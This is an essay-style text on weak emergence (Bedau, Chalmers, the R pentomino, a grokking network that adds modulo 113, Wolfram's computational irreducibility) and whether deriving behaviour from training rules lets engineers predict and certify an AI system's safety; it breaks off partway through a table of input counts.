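# Whether the predictability of weakly emergent systems can be relied on to judge whether an AI system is safe

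## What weak emergence means, and the argument from it to safety

In the philosophy of science, a system's behaviour is weakly emergent if it follows entirely from the rules governing the system's parts but is hard to foresee even for someone who knows those rules. Ant colonies and market prices are standard examples. A market price results entirely from individual trades, but studying one trader closely reveals little about where the price will go.

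Present-day AI systems fit the same description. To build a chatbot, engineers write a training procedure, run it on an enormous amount of text, and find out afterwards what the resulting program can do. Some people reason that if everything the program does follows from its training, engineers can explain and predict its behavior, and so can judge whether it is safe. How good this reasoning is depends partly on what "weakly emergent" means, and two common definitions differ on cases that matter to engineers.

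### Derivable, but only by simulation

The philosopher Mark Bedau gives the stricter definition in *Weak Emergence* (1997). The microstates of a system S are the states of its many parts. A macrostate P is a feature of the whole system that consists entirely of microstates, usually with most of their detail averaged away. A rule D, the microdynamic, determines how the microstates change over time. The external conditions are the starting arrangement, anything that enters the system later and, if D involves chance, each chance event. P is weakly emergent if simulating S is the only way to derive P from D and the external conditions.

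Simulation here means applying D to the starting arrangement, then to the result, and so on until P appears or fails to appear. Many problems in school physics don't require this. A student can find where a thrown ball lands by putting its speed and angle into a formula, without working through the flight. A weakly emergent macrostate can be derived only by going through the steps. Bedau intends this as a claim about which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. A being that could calculate at any speed would finish sooner than a person, but it would still have to go through every step.

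Bedau's simplest example is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It consists of an endless grid of square cells, each alive or dead. At each step, one rule determines every cell's next state from its present state and those of its eight neighbours. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. A living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive and dies otherwise.

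Some patterns are easy to predict. In a two-by-two square of living cells, each cell has three living neighbours and survives, while no dead cell nearby has more than two, so the square never changes. A glider is a pattern of five cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal. Checking those four steps is enough to predict that a lone glider will be a million cells further along the diagonal after four million steps.

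The R pentomino has five cells too. It occupies the middle and right of a top row, the left and centre of the row below, and the middle of the row below that. The first step is easy to work out by hand. The centre cell has four living neighbours and dies, while the two empty corners on the left have three each and come alive, which leaves six living cells. Alcover (2016), in *The number of alive cells in Conway's Game of Life*, lists the next counts as 7, 9, 8, 9, 12, 11, 18 and 11. As far as Bedau knows, the only way to find out whether the pattern will grow for ever is to let the game run. The pattern spreads, throws off gliders, builds small stable objects and destroys some of them, then settles at step 1,103. LifeWiki's *R-pentomino*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of the game, gives the remains as 116 living cells, which form eight two-by-two squares and six gliders, among other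 objects. Every other connected pattern of fewer than six cells settles within ten steps, and nothing about the R pentomino's appearance suggests that it will take 1,103.

Bedau says he has no proof that a shortcut is missing in this case and bases the claim on experience with the game. A firmer result holds for Life in general. Conway proved that patterns in Life can work together as a general-purpose computer, and mathematicians have long known that no single method can determine, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop. So no single method can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle.

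### Unexpected, but deducible

In *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), the philosopher of mind David Chalmers calls a phenomenon weakly emergent when it is unexpected given the principles that govern the lower level. It can usually still be deduced from the lower level in principle, but the deduction may take a fair amount of calculation, which is why the result is unexpected. His example is the glider in Conway's Game of Life.

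The glider also shows how much the two definitions differ. Someone who knew only the birth-death rule would hardly expect a shape that travels across the board, so gliders are weakly emergent by Chalmers's definition. But a lone glider's position after four million steps is not weakly emergent by Bedau's, because simulating four steps and doing a division is enough to calculate it. Chalmers's definition also depends on the observer, because it relies on surprise. In an older note that he attached to the paper, he calls emergence "a psychological property" that varies with what an observer finds interesting and hard to deduce, whereas Bedau's definition is the same for every observer.

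A phenomenon is strongly emergent, in Chalmers's terms, when truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case. He argues that a colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of the brain still could not deduce what it is like to see red. Bedau discusses a related version from the philosopher Timothy O'Connor, in which the whole affects its parts through a power that does not come from them. Bedau finds this "uncomfortably like magic" and can find no flourishing research programme that uses it.

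Scientists who speak of emergence almost always mean the weak kind, according to *What is emergence, after all?* (2025). CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that definitions of the strong kind do not apply to deep learning, the method behind current AI systems. Chalmers lists the behaviour of connectionist networks, an earlier name for the neural networks these systems use, among the emergent properties that remain deducible.

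For an engineer, the choice between Bedau's and Chalmers's definitions starts to matter when somebody finds a shortcut for predicting a model's behaviour. Suppose a team discovers a formula that predicts, from a few easy measurements, whether a model will give dangerous medical advice. By Bedau's definition, the behaviour was never weakly emergent, although people believed it was. By Chalmers's, it was weakly emergent when it surprised everyone, and it may stop being so once everyone has learned to expect it. Calling a behaviour weakly emergent therefore rules out a shortcut only under Bedau's definition. Under Chalmers's, it means that the behaviour was a surprise, and a shortcut may still exist.

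But it is hard to draw a sharp line between simulation and shortcut. Bedau mentions in a footnote the awkward case of a macrostate that can be derived without simulation, but only in vastly more steps than any human could grasp. Some philosophers have proposed treating weak emergence as a matter of degree, measured by how much simulation a derivation needs. The glider's position then scores close to zero, and the fate of the R pentomino scores much higher. An engineer who could forecast a behaviour from a hundredth of a training run would have lowered its degree of emergence without eliminating it. Treating emergence as a matter of degree seems closer to how engineers work than a yes-or-no test does.

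Other philosophers have adjusted the definition or questioned its consequences. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, adds the condition that the macrostates must also be compressible, meaning that a description much shorter than a full listing captures them. This would presumably exclude mere noise, which can be impossible to derive without simulation but which few people would call emergent. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with much less work than carrying it out. In *Setting the Demons Loose*, Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) argues that this property makes prediction impossible only by the highest standards of what counts as a prediction, so rougher forecasts may still be possible.

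### Two derivations in a large model

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, is a neural network made of many simple units arranged in layers. It takes in text as numbers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the outcome on. The final layer produces probabilities for the next word or piece of a word. A large model has billions or trillions of weights, which determine how it responds to any input.

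The weights start as random numbers and are adjusted by a training program, not set by hand. The program repeatedly feeds the network a stretch of text, compares the network's probabilities with the word that comes next, and shifts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely. Developers usually follow this with further rounds in which they reward the kinds of answer they want. Engineers choose the training rules: the architecture (how the units connect), the data, the objective or reward, and the update procedure. A number called the random seed fixes the chance elements of the run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. CSET explains that programmers specify how the network learns, but not how it should produce a given result.

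Two derivations lie between the engineers' choices and anything the model does. Write R for the training rules, s for the seed, W for the finished weights, x for an input and y for the output:

W = Train(R, s)

y = Run(W, x)

Each has the parts that Bedau's definition needs.

| | R pentomino | Training a model | Running the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microstates | each cell, alive or dead | the value of each weight | the number each unit produces |
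| Microdynamic D | the birth-death rule | the update procedure | the arithmetic that the weights fix |
| External conditions | the five starting cells | the starting weights, and the data in their order | the input, and any random draws |
| Macrostate P | growth stops | the finished model has some ability or tendency | the answer is a refusal |

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, tentatively applies Bedau's definition to training, but finds the word "simulation" confusing there. A person can at least imagine a Game of Life pattern as separate from a calculation about it, whereas the calculation that shows which abilities a neural network's training will produce is the training itself. Havlík prefers "realisation", because one derives the ability by bringing it about.

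The seed can strongly affect the result of training. Havlík cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single starting weight by about one part in ten billion had as much effect as replacing all the starting weights with new random ones. Tiny differences in how computer chips round numbers can also change the result. Even someone who knows the training rules perfectly therefore cannot work out the exact weights without also knowing the seed and the hardware.

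Running the finished model takes far less computation than training it. In theory, a network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input. Chatbots' answers vary because the program picks each word partly at random from the model's probabilities, and under Bedau's scheme each pick is another external condition. An engineer who has the weights can also start from W and ignore how training produced them. Predicting what a planned training run will produce is a separate task from explaining what an existing model does, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

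The comparison with the Game of Life is limited because a language model's complexity comes from a different source. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) distinguishes "knowledge-out" emergence, in which simple parts with simple rules produce something intricate, from "knowledge-in" emergence, in which a system that learns or adapts draws its structure from a complicated environment. Life is a clear case of knowledge-out emergence, with one short rule and five cells. A language model, like a brain or an economy, is a case of knowledge-in emergence. Its update procedure may be short, but its external conditions include a vast collection of human writing, and deriving the weights would require all of it.

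Machine-learning researchers use "emergent" in a different sense from philosophers, and the two are easy to confuse. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability of a language model as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Krakauer and colleagues give three-digit addition as an example. A model with six billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Researchers dispute how sudden such jumps are. Other writers call an ability emergent if nobody trained the model for it.

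Weak emergence is different from all of this, because an ability that improves smoothly with size can still be one that nobody could derive without training the model. CSET counts every ability of a neural network as emergent in the older sense. Havlík imagines that engineers had only ever built very large models. Nobody could then say which abilities small models lacked, so Wei's definition could not be applied, but the large models' abilities would still have arisen.

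Krakauer and colleagues think both machine-learning usages have little to do with emergence in any technical sense. They want to keep the word for cases where a new and much shorter description of the system becomes possible. For example, engineers can describe flowing water by its pressure and total mass and ignore the molecules. Replacing a detailed description with a simpler one that ignores most of the detail is called coarse-graining. Their requirement is stricter than Chalmers's. It also differs from Bedau's, because a macrostate can be underivable without simulation whether or not anyone has a short description of its behavior.

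### The argument

With the terms in place, the reassuring line of thought looks like this:

1. The behaviour of an AI system is weakly emergent: it follows from the training rules, the seed and the inputs, with nothing added.
2. So the behaviour is derivable, in principle, from those rules and conditions.
3. So engineers can explain the behaviour and predict it.
4. So engineers can judge whether the system is safe.

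The argument's starting point is modest, and hardly anyone in this literature would contest it. Bedau accepts that weak emergence is everywhere, and allows that even a knife's capacity to slice bread may be weakly emergent relative to its molecules. The step from weak emergence to derivability is then nearly true by definition, since Bedau includes derivation in his definition of weak emergence and Chalmers's standard cases are deducible in principle. Strong emergence would block this step, so the argument depends on the emergence being weak.

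The inference from 2 to 3 is that because a derivation exists, people can use it. Bedau accepts that, in principle, anyone who had the microdynamic and all the relevant external conditions could predict a weakly emergent macrostate with certainty, but only by running a simulation. If the behaviour is weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, any derivation behind a prediction has to be a simulation, which for an AI model means training it or running it. If it is weakly emergent only in Chalmers's sense, a formula or inspecting the weights might be enough.

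Step 4 is a different kind of claim because it covers all the inputs that the system will meet. A single run shows how the model will answer one particular question, provided that the engineer has the weights and fixes the random draws. Calling the system safe means, in the notation above, that Run(W, x) is acceptable for every x in X, where X is the set of all inputs the system will meet. Nobody knows X in advance, and it is large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10^94 possible inputs only twenty pieces long, most of them gibberish, and people routinely give chatbots whole documents. A developer might settle for a weaker claim, for example that fewer than one conversation in a million ends in serious harm. That claim still covers the whole range of use, and one run adds only one case to the evidence for it.

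The R pentomino is a small example of the same gap. Running the pattern for 1,103 steps shows only what it does in those steps. No run can show that it will never start growing again, because that is a claim about every later step. We know it won't from a short argument about the pieces left on the board: the squares cannot change, the oscillating pieces only repeat themselves, and the six gliders fly off without hitting anything.

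## The view that behaviour fixed by known rules can be explained and predicted

The argument that the R pentomino will stay settled works because we can see every cell on the board and know the one rule that governs them. Engineers have the same kind of access to a neural network. They can read every weight, repeat a run with the same seed on the same hardware, and change any number inside the model and observe the effect. By contrast, neuroscientists can record only a small share of a living brain's cells at once, and economists cannot rerun the 2008 financial crisis with a different interest rate. If complete access to a system's rules and parts is ever enough to explain and predict its behaviour, neural networks should be among the easier cases.

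A further advantage, which Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, is that theorists can study the same neural network that engineers run, because it consists of mathematics and code. A physicist's equations for a planet's orbit, by contrast, only describe the planet and may leave out something that matters. Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, concludes that the limits of prediction come more from how hard the networks are to understand than from a mismatch between theory and reality.

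The limits Nguyen describes are considerable. Code and data are easy to copy, but two teams that program the same learning method separately can get noticeably different performance. Most known regularities hold only in closely related settings, unlike gravity, which both pulls an apple down and holds the Moon in orbit. One exception is scaling laws, which researchers use to forecast a model's average error from its size, data and computing power. Engineers have no general rule for telling when an input is too unlike the training data for the model to handle. Several explanations may fit the same behaviour equally well, and some behaviours may have no description short enough for a person to follow. The only explanation would then be the complete list of arithmetic operations, from which an engineer would learn very little.

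Nguyen therefore supplies the best premise for the view without endorsing its conclusion. Kim (2024), in *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?*, goes further. She wants to stop people, particularly lawyers, from treating AI systems as mysterious agents with minds of their own, so she asks what emerges in a neural network. She answers that it is only the capacity to produce numbers in response to new data. A single unit lacks this capacity, much as a single brick offers no shelter. But the capacity comes entirely from the layers' arithmetic, and a model can do nothing else. Kim classes the capacity as weakly emergent and holds that the interactions of the parts can explain it "exhaustively".

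Kim says that the parts explain the capacity and also that they exhaustively *determine* it, and she treats the two claims as much the same. But the R pentomino's rule and starting cells determine its whole history without explaining why it takes so long to settle. Her definition of weak emergence doesn't mention simulation, so it leaves open whether anyone can find the outcome without running the system. She grants that outputs are hard to predict in practice because of the number of operations, the hidden patterns in the data and the use of randomness. She uses "black box" to mean only that people have limited insight into how the numbers translate into meaning. But that insight is most of what an engineer lacks when judging whether a model is safe.

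Kim's conclusion about responsibility is easier to accept. She thinks lawyers should stop looking for agency inside the machine and work out how to deal with "increasingly dispersed and distanced human causation", in which many people each contribute something to a system and its use. People chose the data, wrote the training program and released the model, even if none of them could foresee a particular answer. Prediction still matters to responsibility, because courts deciding whether somebody was negligent commonly ask what harm that person could reasonably have foreseen.

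### Lovelace, Turing, Wiener and Samuel

The idea behind Kim's note is much older than neural networks. The English mathematician Ada Lovelace translated an article about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. In her *Notes by the Translator* (1843), she warned readers against exaggerating the machine's powers. She wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

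Lovelace's remark fits a program that somebody wrote by hand, because a person has to know the steps of a calculation to order the Analytical Engine to perform it. Engineers who train a network specify only the training procedure, so her remark is true of the training program but much less clearly true of the resulting model.

The mathematician Alan Turing took up the remark a century later in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He considered a version of it, that a machine can never take us by surprise. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency", he replied, largely because he had not calculated carefully enough what to expect of them. He traced the contrary belief to a false assumption, which he found common among mathematicians and philosophers, that when a mind meets a fact, "all consequences of that fact spring into the mind simultaneously with it". Someone who knows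 every rule a machine follows can still have most of the work of predicting its behaviour left to do.

Turing's surprises are weakly emergent in Chalmers's sense, since more calculation would have removed them. They are therefore consistent with the claim that behaviour can be derived from known rules. But they show that someone who knows the rules still needs time to work out what behaviour follows from them.

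Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), worried mainly about time. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejects the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it, and the comfort people drew from that belief. His example is a program that plays checkers (draughts). It scores each possible move by factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, and from time to time it stops to review past games and change how much each factor counts. After ten to twenty hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

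Wiener accepts that people may be able to understand any machine they build "sooner or later". But the machine may finish its task long before they understand it, and then their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. A huge stock of unsold bottles could bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

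Arthur Samuel, who had written the best-known checkers program of this kind at IBM, replied in the same journal that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote, and apart from the odd malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (*Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, Today in Science History). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel kept to this opinion. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) praised an earlier paper of Wiener's as level-headed and contrasted it with the 1960 article.

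Samuel and Wiener can both be right, because they were partly arguing about different things. Samuel's claim is about where a machine's behaviour comes from, while Wiener's is about how soon people can understand it. As Turing also argued, a programmer may have specified every rule by which subsidiary aims arise and still not know which ones will arise. The checkers program is an awkward example for Samuel here, because a programmer who could foresee its every move could presumably have gone on beating it. Samuel's position rules out strong emergence and supports Kim's case for looking to the people involved, but it offers little help to someone who must soon decide whether to release a system.

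### A network that learned to add

Defenders of the view need a case in which people understood what training produced. The best one is the small network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which was trained on addition modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after nine is two because the count starts again at twelve. Here it starts again at 113, so 60 + 70 gives 130 − 113 = 17.

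The network was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind chatbots, with a little over 200,000 weights. It received two numbers from 0 to 112 and scored each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, without programming in a method for addition, and kept the rest for testing. Afterwards Nanda worked out from the weights how the network added.

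The network in effect used five dials, each with 113 evenly spaced marks, at frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the dial with frequency 14, adding 1 to a number moves the hand 14 marks round. The network stored each hand's position as the cosine and sine of its angle. For a number a at frequency k, the angle is w × a, where w = 2πk/113.

To add a and b, the network has to add two angles when it holds only their cosines and sines. The middle of the network does this with two identities from school trigonometry:

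cos w(a + b) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa × cos wb + cos wa × sin wb

The final weights then compare the combined angle with the angle of every possible answer c:

cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) × cos wc + sin w(a + b) × sin wc

The cosine of zero is 1 and no cosine is larger, so the right answer gets the highest possible score.

For the sum 60 + 70 at frequency 14, the number 60 moves the hand 840 marks, which is seven full turns and 49 marks. The number 70 moves it 980 marks, which is eight full turns and 76 marks. The cosine and sine are −0.914 and 0.405 for 60, and −0.468 and −0.884 for 70. Putting these into the first two identities gives a cosine of 0.786 and a sine of 0.619, which place the hand at mark 12. Adding the marks directly confirms this, since 49 + 76 = 125, which is one full turn and 12 marks. The number 17 moves the hand 238 marks, which is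 two full turns and 12 marks, so it matches exactly and scores 1.

One dial isn't enough, because some wrong answers come very close. The number 25 puts the hand on mark 11, next door to mark 12, and scores 0.998. The network gets round this by adding up the scores from all five frequencies. A wrong answer that does well on one dial does badly on another:

| Possible answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
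|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

No wrong answer gets a higher total than 2.6. (The table counts the frequencies equally, while the real network gives some more weight than others.)

People are good at finding patterns in numbers, so an explanation like this needs testing, which Nanda and colleagues did by altering the network. When they removed the part of the internal signal that carries the five frequencies, the network did worse than random guessing. When they instead removed all the other frequencies from the output, its error fell by 70%. Replacing 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer with short trigonometric formulas raised the error by only 3% and didn't change accuracy. The formulas fit the other 79 units less well, so the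 explanation is incomplete, but it covers nearly everything that matters to the network's answers.

The team trained four more networks with different random seeds. All four used the same algorithm but at different frequencies, such as 2, 9, 19 and 31 in one network and 40, 44 and 53 in another. Someone who knew the training rules but not the seed might therefore have predicted the algorithm, but would have had to look at the weights to find the frequencies. The algorithm can also change with the set-up. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes a finding by Zhong and colleagues that some networks learn modular addition by another method, which they named "pizza" in contrast to the "clock" method above, and that one network can run several methods in parallel.

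### How the circuit grew

Nanda and colleagues also studied when the network learned to add. Early on, it got all its training pairs right but still failed on most of the others. Then, after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs), its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. To someone watching only the test results, the ability would seem to have appeared suddenly.

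Once the team knew the algorithm, they could go back and look for it in saved copies of the network. They defined two progress measures, both based on loss, the error that training reduces. Restricted loss is the network's error with only the five key frequencies left in its output. A fall in restricted loss means that the trigonometric circuit is improving. Excluded loss is the error on the training pairs without those five frequencies. A network that has only memorised the pairs does almost as well without the frequencies, so a rise in excluded loss means that it has begun to rely on the circuit.

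The measures divide the run into three phases. Until about epoch 1,400, the network memorises the training pairs and does not use the key frequencies. From then until about epoch 9,400, excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stay flat. The circuit is growing, but the memorised answers still outweigh its output on new pairs. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the memorised answers fade and test performance jumps.

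The likely cause is weight decay, a part of the update procedure that steadily shrinks the weights. The trigonometric circuit can get the training pairs right with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so the shrinking favours it. Without weight decay or another method with a similar effect, the networks never learned to handle new pairs.

This is good support for the view, because an ability that seemed to appear suddenly had a traceable history, which researchers found by reading the weights. But they found it afterwards, using the five frequencies they took from the finished network. They mention a version of excluded loss that tries all 56 possible frequencies and so doesn't need the finished network, but a researcher would have to know already that the network was going to add with waves to think of using it. The team also couldn't say in advance when the jump would come. All five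 networks finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, then took different lengths of time to complete the later stages of training.

Modular addition is also unusually easy to explain. The network has one task with known answers, and the mathematics of adding angles is centuries old. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) suggests that only two families of circuits matter much to the network's error, one that memorises and one that generalises. A large language model has many circuits for much harder tasks, which often have no agreed right answer. Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks on this one task. They are unsure whether explanations that people can understand exist for everything a large model does.

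The size of the input set matters even more for judging safety. An engineer could quickly test the adding network on all 12,769 pairs and know how it behaves on every input it will ever receive. The explanation of how the network works is scientifically interesting, but nobody needs it to check the network. Nobody can list all the inputs a chatbot might receive, so an explanation would be far more useful there, but it is also far harder to get.

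### Predicting, intervening and designing

The view is most defensible as a description of what a science of AI might achieve. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) set out what such a science would involve in *Position*, and criticise developers for mostly taking a finished model as given and patching whatever they dislike instead of asking why training produced the behaviour. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, makes a similar criticism and compares studying finished models to an autopsy, which establishes the cause of death too late to help the patient.

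Biderman and colleagues name three capabilities that would show progress, each harder than the last. Researchers would first learn to predict a property of a model from its training set-up, before the run ends and preferably before it starts. They would then learn to notice when a run is likely to turn out badly and correct it, for instance by changing the mix of data when a bias begins to form. Finally, they would learn to design training procedures that reliably produce properties chosen in advance.

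The paper describes these capabilities as necessary but not sufficient signs of understanding. Someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a good recipe by trying thousands of them, without knowing why it worked. With the adding network, for example, Nanda and colleagues learned by trial that training on 60% or more of the pairs makes the network generalise at once, while with 10% or 20% it still hasn't generalised after 40,000 epochs. These results give useful control over the outcome, but nobody derived the percentages from the training rules.

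Biderman and colleagues reject the objection that networks are too complicated or too random for theory, on the grounds that thermodynamics and genetics deal successfully with processes full of chance. They expect theories of AI to be approximate and limited in scope. This is a weaker claim than the original argument made, since an approximate theory of training would not let engineers derive every answer a model might give.

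They write that the field is "far from having a scientific theory of AI". They think research on memorisation, the tendency of language models to repeat passages of their training text word for word, has come further than most. Researchers there predicted, before running the experiment, that a model would be more likely to memorise text it met late in training. The first results showed no such effect, but later studies with better methods confirmed the prediction. Even so, nobody can yet say which passages a large model will memorise until they have trained it.

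Designing a system's behaviour is even further off. Biderman and colleagues describe an open problem involving a program that generates pictures of people at work. Suppose its developers want the share of women in each profession to match official US employment figures. Training the program on pictures with exactly those shares doesn't produce that match, and they know of no training method that does.

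## The view that a large model's behaviour can be learned only by running it

Biderman and colleagues expect better theories to make the results of training easier to predict. Other writers think much of the difficulty is permanent, because no method can predict what a large model will do much faster than running it.

Much of this view is already in Bedau's paper. He puts "predicted" in quotation marks when he says that people can predict weakly emergent states, because they can do so only by watching the system unfold step by step. Following the physicist James Crutchfield and colleagues, he says that the work grows roughly in proportion to how far ahead one wants to see. Tracking the R pentomino to step 1,000 takes at least ten times the work of tracking it to step 100, whereas a lone glider's position is no harder to find after four million steps than after four thousand. Bedau expects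 some readers to agree with the philosopher M. A. Stone that watching a system unfold is "no prediction at all".

That may be too harsh, since a fast computer can simulate a slow system before the system itself reaches the same point. Meteorologists simulate tomorrow's weather today, and engineers can run a copy of a model before releasing it to the public. But if the only way to derive a harmful answer is to run the model until it gives that answer, engineers can discover the harm only by producing it. This may not matter much in a sealed test, where a wrong dose of medicine shown only to a tester harms nobody. It matters more in training, because engineers would have to build a planned model to find out whether it could help someone make a weapon, and if it could, the dangerous model would already exist.

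A test run also has to match what happens later. Bedau points out that predicting a system open to outside influences requires knowing all of those influences in advance. Conversations with chatbots are open in this sense, because what the user types next depends partly on the chatbot's last answer.

The same difficulty affects explanation. Bedau describes derivations by simulation as "awash with accidental information" and sometimes too detailed for anyone to survey. A model that uses a trillion weights for each piece of a word does about two trillion arithmetic operations per piece, so an answer of 500 pieces takes about 10^15. Checking the operations for that one answer at one per second would take about 30 million years. Bedau adds that so much detail can hide a simpler explanation at the level of the whole system. A short explanation may therefore exist even when the derivation is very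 long.

### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, named the general idea computational irreducibility. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he writes that scientists have usually assumed that once they find a system's rules, they will also find an easy way to predict its behaviour. The assumption holds for his example of an idealised planet, because a formula gives the planet's position at any future time. It also holds for some cellular automata, systems like the Game of Life in which simple rules update a grid of cells, when the pattern just repeats. Other automata produce patterns for which he can see no such shortcut, and he takes these to be computationally irreducible.

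If a model is irreducible, engineers have to run it to learn what it will do, even though they can read every one of its weights exactly. This differs from the problem chaos poses for weather forecasters, who go wrong partly because nobody can measure the atmosphere precisely enough.

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram applies the idea to trained systems. To see the process clearly, he replaces the neural network with a grid of black and white cells. Each position in the grid uses one of two rules to work out its colour from three cells in the row above. The top row contains a single black cell, and the goal is a pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps. Training repeatedly switches the rule at one random position and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse.

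A person can solve this puzzle by hand. A lone black cell stays black forever under the first rule and turns white under the second, so one solution is to use the second rule at a single position, 50 steps down, and the first rule everywhere else. Wolfram's random changes also reach the goal, but they normally miss this solution. Most of the grids they produce make tangled patterns that happen to die out at the right moment.

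Wolfram compares machine learning in general to building a wall from whatever stones are lying about instead of making bricks that fit. He thinks people can trace the steps of the finished system but shouldn't expect a "global human-level explanation" of why it works. He also concludes that engineers who want a broad guarantee of what a system will do must make it computationally reducible, which prevents it from using the full power of computation.

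Wolfram grants that every irreducible system contains "pockets" of reducibility, which is why physicists can describe a gas without following its molecules. The smooth curves that researchers see when they plot a model's error during training may be another example. He doesn't know whether such pockets will coincide with anything people care about.

The grid experiment shows that a blind search can succeed without finding a tidy mechanism. It is weaker evidence that the result has no tidy description, because Wolfram judges this mainly from pictures that look complicated. The weights of the network that learned to add also looked meaningless until Nanda worked out that they encoded a few trigonometric identities. One possible reason for the difference is weight decay, which pushed that network towards solutions with small weights. The random changes in the grid were under no similar pressure.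 Real models may contain both sorts of solution, and the grid experiment doesn't show in what proportion.

### Havlík, Worden and Ball

Havlík prefers to say that engineers "realise" an ability, where Bedau would say that they simulate it. He thinks nobody can work out a network's abilities from what each unit does, or what each unit does from the abilities. He thinks the same is true of training data. Engineers cannot infer everything a model will learn from its training set, because the model may miss some patterns and pick up others that no person has noticed. They also cannot tell from an ability which examples produced it.

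Havlík contrasts this with ordinary programs, whose execution he calls fully predictable because a programmer can follow them rule by rule. He overstates the difference. The Game of Life is an ordinary program with one short rule, and a prediction should spare us from having to follow it step by step. Havlík also denies that we could ever satisfactorily deduce how a network generalises from a detailed description of its units. Nanda and colleagues came close to such a deduction for the adding network, though Havlík's claim may still hold for large models.

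*AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026) begins with how engineers make other machines safe. A steam locomotive is complicated, but it almost never leaves the rails, so its designers needn't consider what it would do in a field or on a beach. On this account, tests are useful mainly because they support a theory of the machine, which then covers untested cases.

Worden's example of a machine without a theory is a program that multiplies by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. If it gets 120 test sums right, users know that those 120 entries are correct, but any other entry might be wrong. Users can trust a pocket calculator more because its designers can prove that its method works for every pair of numbers. Worden thinks a large neural network is like the table, because the only theory of it is the list of its weights, and the only way to get a prediction from the list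 is to run the network. When the network passes a test, "it has only passed that test case, and nothing more". He adds that no future engineer or superintelligence could do better.

This goes too far, because a page of trigonometry explains nearly everything the adding network does. A list of weights therefore need not be the shortest theory of a network. The table is also a poor comparison in one respect, since each of its entries can be wrong without affecting the others, whereas a network uses the same weights for many answers. That is how the adding network could get sums right that were not in its training data. But shared weights don't guarantee that an untested answer is acceptable, and Worden is right that a guarantee needs more than a list of passed tests.

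Worden proposes putting the network inside a larger system that can veto its outputs, and basing the safety case on the whole system. He accepts, for example, that a self-driving taxi may be safe if its expected record is better than a human driver's and nobody can sabotage it. But engineers can estimate that record only by extrapolating from journeys the taxi has already made, which seems to be invalid by his own argument about tests. For a chatbot, the designers of the veto would also have to predict what people might do with an answer, and Worden admits that theories of human behaviour don't predict this well.

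In Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, the AI policy writer Dean Ball accepts Wolfram's account but draws a milder conclusion. He compares neural networks to markets and biological evolution, which produce order without a designer. He expects part of any large network to remain beyond rational explanation, and warns that laws demanding perfect explainability will age badly. But he expects "diligent engineering" to make these systems "fairly predictable, maybe even very predictable", though never perfectly so.

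A reader objected that a market keeps adapting, while a trained network with fixed weights does not. Ball replied that the finished model is a "frozen" order and may be just as hard to understand. He added that research into how networks work might still go as far as people need. When another reader asked why anyone should trust such systems to be safe, he said his essay had been about interpretability.

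A system can be irreducible and still roughly predictable, much as Tabatabaei Ghomi argued, because a forecast can leave out most of the detail. How much it can leave out depends on the danger. A forecast that a model will give correct medical advice 99% of the time could help a hospital compare two products, but it would not show which patients will get incorrect advice.

### Too many inputs to run

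If running a model were the only way to learn what it does, engineers could judge it completely only by running it on everything it might receive. Suppose that a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 words and that every prompt is exactly 100 words long. There are 100,000 choices for each word, so the number of possible prompts is

100,000^100 = (10^5)^100 = 10^500

If the testers had a billion computers, each running the model on a thousand prompts a second, they could run it on 10^12 prompts a second.

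| Length of prompt | Possible prompts | Time to run them all |
|---|---|---|
| 4 words | 10^20 | about 3 years |
| 5 words | 10^25 | about 300,000 years |
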